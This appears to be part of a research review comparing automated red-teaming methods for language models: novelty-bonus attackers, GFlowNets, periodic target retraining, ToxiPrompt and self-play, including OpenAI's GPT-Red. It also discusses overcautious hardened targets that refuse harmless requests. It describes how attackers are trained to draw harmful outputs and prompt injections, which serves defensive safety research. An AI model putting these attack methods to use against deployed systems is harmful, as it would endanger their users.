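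A cross-test compares two attackers, A and B. The researchers train a copy of the target to refuse A's successful test cases, then attack this hardened copy with B's. Any test case that still works exploits a weakness that training on A's test cases didn't fix. Suppose A found four kinds of failure, and B found those four plus six more, with equal numbers of test cases for each of the ten. If each kind needs its own fix, 60% of B's test cases still work on the copy hardened against A, and none of A's work on the copy hardened against B. But if 95% of B's test cases had belonged to the four shared kinds, only 5% would still work, even though B would still have found all ten kinds.

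Researchers can also test hardened targets on attacks from other sources. Zhao and colleagues did this and found that DiveR-CT's test cases gave the best protection. This kind of test is closest to what a developer wants from red-teaming, but a target that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so researchers should also include harmless requests.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 attackers against five targets and found that PPO with novelty bonuses failed in two ways. The attacker succeeded against GPT-2 and Dolly, which had little safety training, but its test cases were not very diverse. Its test cases against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat were diverse, but none drew a response that scored above 0.2 for harm. Only against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were its test cases both moderately successful and moderately diverse.

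Their alternative is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. In the notation used so far, the attacker should write test case x with probability

π(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(s(x)/β) / Z

where s(x) is the average logarithm of the failure classifier's score over five responses, β is 0.1 and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the same form as the best attacker under a KL penalty, with the logarithm of the score in place of the score itself. If the reference model considers two test cases equally likely, and one always scores 0.91 and the other 0.90, the attacker should write the first only about 12% more often. A test case that always scores 0.9 should appear about 360 times as often as one that always scores 0.5.

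The training method also differs from PPO. For each test case, the loss is

(log Z + log π(x) − log π_ref(x) − s(x)/β)²

This is zero when the attacker writes x exactly as often as it should. If the attacker writes x too often, training makes x less likely, even if x always succeeds. PPO's KL penalty has a similar effect, but it is very weak at the weights Hong and colleagues used.

The loss can also be computed for any text, while PPO needs output from the current attacker. Lee and colleagues therefore take about half their training examples from a store of earlier test cases, which helps the attacker relearn successful attacks it has stopped generating. They generate many of the rest at random temperatures between 0.5 and 2.0 to explore more widely.

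Sampling in proportion to reward can leave out successful test cases, because the reward includes the reference model's probability. Lee and colleagues give three test cases that are all successful and grammatical, but the reference model assigns one of them more than 10²⁴ times the probability of either of the others. An attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would never write those two in practice. Changing β didn't solve this. In their tests, the GFlowNet attacker lost either much of its diversity or much of its success.

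They therefore added a second stage. They collected every test case from the first stage that scored above 0.7, excluding those to which the reference model assigned an extremely low probability. They then retrained the attacker from its starting point to imitate these cases, weighting them equally. This took about two hours, compared with more than 41 for the first stage. Against Llama 2, the novelty-trained attacker had no successes to collect, while their first stage collected 9,021 test cases and the retrained attacker succeeded 63% of the time.

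### What the GFlowNet comparison shows

The most detailed results are for attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it. Lee and colleagues also tried each attacker's test cases on ten other models, and hardened a copy of Gemma with each attacker's test cases:

| Attacker | Success against Gemma | Success against ten other models | Success of the retrained GFlowNet against Gemma hardened on this attacker's test cases |
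|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with five examples | 18.3% | 7.7% to 27.3% | 82.5% |
| Fine-tuned on known harmful prompts | 3.9% | 0.2% to 6.3% | 92.3% |
| Trained for success only | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one | 81.1% |
| Trained with novelty bonuses | 0% | 0% | 85.2% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% | 88.1% |
| GFlowNet, retrained on successes | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% | 3.8% |

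The success-only attacker wrote nearly identical test cases that worked on Gemma and one other model. The retrained GFlowNet's test cases worked on all ten models, which is good evidence that they exploited several weaknesses. In a separate test, 65% of the test cases from an attacker trained against Llama 2 worked on GPT-4o.

The result for the novelty-trained attacker is harder to interpret. It began as the fine-tuned model in the second row, which already succeeded 3.9% of the time, or 15.0% according to an appendix table. Training with the bonuses therefore made it worse at attacking. One would expect this if the novelty weights were too high for a target that rarely fails, but Lee and colleagues don't report the weights they used.

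The GFlowNet attacker also received a more useful signal from near misses. When a test case's score rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the ordinary success reward grows by only 0.009, and a tiny loss of novelty can cancel that. The score's logarithm grows by 2.3, or 23 after division by β. Some of the GFlowNet's advantage on safer targets may come from this scale rather than from how it handles diversity. Combining the novelty bonuses with a logarithmic success score would have helped separate these two explanations.

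The hardening test also provides little evidence about novelty bonuses, because the novelty-trained attacker had found no failures to fix. The 85.2% in its row matches the GFlowNet's success rate against the original Gemma to two decimal places.

Lee and colleagues measured the diversity of test cases by the distance between their sentence embeddings. They didn't count harm categories, so their attacker might have written varied test cases about a single kind of harm.

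### Fixing what the attacker has already found

*Active Attacks*, which shares two authors with the GFlowNet paper, reports that this happened. In its printed examples for one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, all the test cases from the novelty-trained attacker are about weaknesses in computer networks, and all those from the first-stage GFlowNet attacker are about finding out where someone is or lives. Each set falls into only one of the 11 harm categories used by Llama Guard 2, the failure classifier.

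The proposed remedy changes the target during training:

1. Train a GFlowNet attacker for 1,000 steps and save every successful test case.
2. Instruct the target to refuse each saved test case, then fine-tune the target on those refusals.
3. Return the attacker to its starting point and empty its store of recent test cases.
4. Repeat until the attacker has trained for 5,000 steps in total, then train a fresh attacker to imitate everything saved along the way.

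With this procedure, the attacker reached six of the 11 categories. The extra fine-tuning added only about 6% to the training time.

Retraining the target acts like a novelty reward because it lowers the success score for familiar attacks. Suppose test cases about privacy have a success score of 0.95, those about hate have a score of 0.60, and the reference model considers them equally likely. With β at 0.1 and the ordinary score as the reward, the best attacker writes about 33 times as many test cases about privacy as about hate. If retraining lowers the privacy score to 0.05, the best attacker writes about 245 times as many about hate as about privacy.

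Unlike an embedding bonus, this method treats two test cases as similar if training the target to refuse one also makes it refuse the other, which is close to what a developer means by a single weakness. In the bookshop example, one fix would stop the teacher's claim from earning reward for any novel. Padding an old attack with irrelevant text earns nothing unless the padding gets it past the new defense, and a new but harmless prompt earns nothing.

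Whether novelty-trained attackers find more kinds of failure depends on how the target generalizes from its refusals. If the target learns to refuse only particular phrases, the attacker can earn reward by rewording its prompts. If the target learns to refuse far too much, the attacker can no longer find weaknesses that still exist in the original model.

The reset matters because an attacker that has collapsed may write almost only test cases that the target now refuses. These would all get similar low scores, leaving little for training to reinforce. Tava's co-trained attackers had no resets and faced much smaller target updates, which may be why adaptation only delayed their narrowing. But resets could also help without any change to the target, since fresh attackers may happen to settle on different weaknesses. The published comparisons don't include an attacker that restarts against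 an unchanged target, so they can't separate the effect of resetting the attacker from the effect of updating the target.

*Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler method that changes only the reward, not the target. The attacker gets no reward for prompts it has already discovered, so it has to keep looking for new ones. As with a novelty bonus, how well this works must depend on how the program determines whether two prompts are alike.

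The same paper proposes training two attackers together and rewarding the KL divergence between them, so that they search different regions. It reports that both techniques made existing attackers more effective and more diverse. But KL divergence compares the probabilities of exact strings, so two attackers could earn a large reward by phrasing the same attack differently.

### Six categories of harm

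The count of six comes from examples for one target. The examples for the other three cover six, five and four categories. The paper prints only six examples for each target, so these attackers may have reached categories that it doesn't show.

Some of the examples also may not be real failures. One of the six for Qwen is an ordinary question about how to treat tetanus, which Llama Guard 2 counted as harmful specialized advice. Another, for Gemma, asks about Spanish laws against attacking people. A developer might not want to fix either reply.

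*Active Attacks* also introduces a score called categorical distance, the average cosine distance between the category labels of test cases. The distance between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so the score is the chance that two randomly chosen test cases have different labels. An attacker whose test cases all fall in one category scores 0, and one whose test cases are divided evenly among six scores about 0.83. On all four targets, the novelty-trained and GFlowNet attackers produced test cases with fairly diverse embeddings but scored poorly on categorical distance, while the attacker with periodic retraining scored well.

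This is better evidence than the printed examples, but the score measures balance more than coverage. An attacker with 90% of its test cases in one category and the rest spread evenly over five others scores only 0.19, while one that splits its test cases evenly between two categories scores 0.50. Failed test cases also have their own label, so an attacker can raise its score by mixing failures with successes from a single category. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside the success rate.

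### Each attacker against the other's hardened target

The cross-tests don't depend on category labels. For each attacker, the researchers hardened a fresh copy of the target with 1,024 of its test cases, then attacked it with test cases from the others. The next table gives average success rates over three runs:

| Target | Retraining method against target hardened on novelty-trained attacker | Reverse | Retraining method against target hardened on GFlowNet | Reverse |
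|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.2% | 2.9% | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.3% | 0% | 26.2% | 0.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | 0% | 31.3% | 0.26% |

For every target, test cases collected with periodic retraining protected the target against nearly everything the other two attackers wrote, but test cases from those attackers left it open to many of the attacks written with periodic retraining. One would expect this if the retraining method found the weaknesses the other two found, as well as others.

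The paper's headline figure is an improvement of more than 400 times (31.28% divided by 0.07%). This ratio is not very informative because the denominator is so close to zero. The same calculation for Gemma gives about 40. The results also varied between runs, and the standard deviation for the 31.28% was about 25 percentage points.

Overcautious targets could explain part of the result. For every target, the copy hardened with the retraining method resisted more than 99% of attacks on average, and its training data may have included harmless questions like the one about tetanus. A model trained to refuse such questions may refuse more requests of every kind. The researchers checked Qwen's general ability on six standard tests and found little change, but those tests don't measure how often a model refuses reasonable requests.

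The novelty-trained attacker's individual runs also suggest that its attacks were narrow. The averages and standard deviations for Gemma imply that one of the three runs failed almost completely, while the other two succeeded nearly every time. Against the copy hardened on GFlowNet's test cases, essentially all of one successful attacker's test cases still worked, and none of the other's did. If an attacker had a wide range of attacks, it would be more likely that some still worked and others failed.

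### With and without the novelty bonus

The same experiments include an attacker trained for success only, with a basic policy gradient algorithm called REINFORCE. Comparing it with the novelty-trained attacker comes closer to the question of what the bonus adds. This table shows the average share of attacks that each hardened target resisted, over six attack methods:

| Target | Hardened on success-only attacker | Hardened on novelty-trained attacker |
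|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.7% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.8% | 79.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| Average | 81.5% | 82.9% |

The novelty bonus made little difference. The two attackers also did about equally well against each other's hardened targets. On average, 17% of the novelty-trained attacker's test cases worked on targets hardened against the success-only attacker, and 13% worked in the other direction.

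Results were similar when the researchers used test cases found against the small Qwen model to harden nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. On eight of the nine, the resistance gained from the two attackers' test cases differed by less than 2.5 percentage points. On the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B, the novelty-trained attacker's test cases did better by 15 points. On six of the nine, test cases from an untrained attacker shown five examples protected the model better than the novelty-trained attacker's did, by about 1.5 to 12 points. Test cases from the retraining method raised resistance to at least 97% on all nine.

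These results conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that test cases from the original novelty-trained attacker protected a target better than those from a success-only attacker. Their novelty-trained attacker had bonuses for both wording and meaning, while the baseline in *Active Attacks* had only the embedding-based bonus for meaning. The weight of that bonus is unknown, and at least two of the baseline's 12 runs found almost no failures. The comparison also isn't fully controlled, since one attacker used PPO and the other REINFORCE.

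Retraining the target can be combined with rewarding novelty. Both the novelty-trained attacker and the success-only attacker became better at getting past hardened targets when the researchers added periodic retraining.

### Exploring first and attacking later

Another possible remedy is to separate the search for variety from the search for failures. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) first trains an attacker only for novelty in wording and meaning, compared with the rest of the current batch. A second model then paraphrases the results to add variety. In the next stage, the attacker is also rewarded for toxic replies. It keeps some of its novelty reward, and the KL penalty gradually weakens so that the attacker can move further from the first stage's output.

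The second stage scores each test case by the worst of several replies, using a threshold that rises during training. Moderately toxic replies earn useful reward early on, but later the attacker needs more extreme ones. This could help in cases like Gemma, where the novelty-trained attacker failed, apparently because successes were too rare for their reward to compete with the novelty bonus.

With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the target, the results included:

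| Attacker | Overlap in wording (SelfBLEU) | Share of distinct word pairs | Toxicity of replies | Harm as rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curiosity method | 0.466 | 0.341 | 0.158 | 0.333 |
| Retrained GFlowNet | 0.433 | 0.405 | 0.568 | 0.467 |
| CALM | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.610 | 0.517 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.030 | 0.946 | 0.651 | 0.850 |

CALM, a newer curiosity method that gives its novelty bonus token by token, beat the GFlowNet attacker on every measure here. This makes it hard to argue that novelty bonuses are inherently worse than sampling in proportion to reward.

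ToxiPrompt's advantage in variety is harder to judge. Lee and Lee measured diversity only by wording, and they used the same or similar measures in training or to choose the final model. Their attacker works from prompts written by human red-teamers, so some of the variety may come from those prompts. Several of the top-scoring examples mix languages, which lowers word overlap without necessarily revealing a new failure.

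The human ratings are independent of the reward, but they measure how harmful the replies are, not how many kinds of failure the attacker finds. For each method, three people rated 20 replies drawn from the 30 most harmful, so an attacker with only one very damaging attack could do well. The ablations kept the novelty reward in place, so they don't show how much of the result depends on it.

### Training attacker and target together

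In self-play, the target adapts continually instead of after every thousand steps. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a single model rewrite a given request as the attacker, then answer the rewritten version as the target. The attacker earns reward when the target gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and when the rewritten request keeps its original intent. No part of the reward depends on novelty. The model can reason privately before it writes in either role.

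The argument for self-play comes from game theory. If a refusal always scores zero and harmful answers score below zero, the target can guarantee itself at least zero by refusing everything. At an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, no test case can therefore draw an answer that scores below zero, because the attacker would switch to it. So in principle, self-play pushes the attacker to find every kind of failure. But this guarantee covers only failures that the reward model recognizes, and real training stops well before equilibrium.

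Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, attacks from self-play were 17.8% more diverse by embedding similarity than attacks from a model trained against a fixed target. An earlier version of the paper reports that, on Llama 3.1 8B, diversity rose over time under self-play but fell against the fixed target, where attacks increasingly took the form of disinformation campaigns whatever the original request.

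However, an adapting target wasn't enough to keep attacks diverse, since self-play without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks in the same experiments. By the end, the attacker facing a fixed target kept the original intent of the requests it received only about half the time. Some of its lost diversity may have come from ignoring those varied requests, which a stricter penalty might have prevented.

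Self-play also produced a more robust target than training on a fixed collection of attacks. When both kinds of training included ordinary conversations, one set of adversarial requests succeeded 24% of the time after self-play and 43% after training on the fixed collection. For another set, the rates were 14% and 25%. But the self-play model complied with only 81% of harmless requests designed to look suspicious, compared with 89% for the other model, so part of its robustness came from greater caution. Liu and colleagues didn't compare self-play with a novelty bonus.

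OpenAI's GPT-Red uses self-play on a far larger scale. In the announcement that accompanied the paper by Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI says the attacker earns reward for causing a valid failure, and mentions no reward for diversity. Variety is supposed to come from the targets, which improve until GPT-Red is "forced to discover stronger and more diverse attacks". The training procedure in the paper also bases the reward on success. Beutel and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly rewarded OpenAI's earlier attackers for differing from their own past attempts.

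GPT-Red has other sources of variety. Each round assigns it a scenario, a goal and one of several targets, so it can't keep choosing an easy subject. An attack that exploits a quirk of one target may also fail on the next. This resembles giving an attacker a list of topics, but the attacker can still use the same tactic for all of them.

The announcement offers some indirect evidence that GPT-Red's attacks were not all alike. In the prompt injection competition, which used scenarios and goals that were not part of its training, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. An early version also discovered a new class of direct prompt injections. These worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on attacks from GPT-Red.

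OpenAI also reports that only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still works on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence of coverage, since a target can learn to resist everything one attacker tries and still have weaknesses that the attacker never found. A cross-test with an independently trained attacker would be more informative. The announcement includes neither such a test nor a measure of how varied GPT-Red's attacks are.

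### How fair were the comparisons?

Most of the evidence against novelty-trained attackers comes from researchers who were proposing other methods and had more reason to tune those than the novelty-trained baseline. This needn't involve bad faith, but it makes a poor result for the baseline less convincing, especially when the paper doesn't list the baseline's settings.

The baselines' results also vary between tests. The original curiosity method found no failures in Gemma-2b-it, while a version with only the embedding bonus succeeded almost every time in two of three runs against the newer Gemma 3 4B. The retrained GFlowNet clearly beat the curiosity method in its developers' own tests but did worse than CALM in tests by Lee and Lee. These results don't contradict each other, because the targets and failure classifiers differed, but they suggest that rankings depend heavily on the setup.

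Adjusting the novelty weights for each target would probably have helped. Zhao and colleagues found that the original weights worked poorly on safer targets, and an attacker that becomes less successful than when it started is a strong sign of the same problem. But a tester who needs many long training runs to find a usable weight for every new model has good reason to prefer a method that works without them. It's also not clear that better weights would broaden the successful runs in *Active Attacks*, where the attackers easily drew harmful replies but their test cases stayed within one category.

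The broad harm categories don't seem to have hidden much variety in the novelty-trained attacker's failures. Llama Guard 2 groups fraud, theft, drug offenses and hacking as nonviolent crimes, so an attacker could find four different kinds of failure and get credit for one category. But this attacker's printed examples were all about computer networks, and several mentioned the same type of attack. A finer list would have made it look even narrower, and might also have shown that the retraining method's six categories contained only one or two kinds of failure each.
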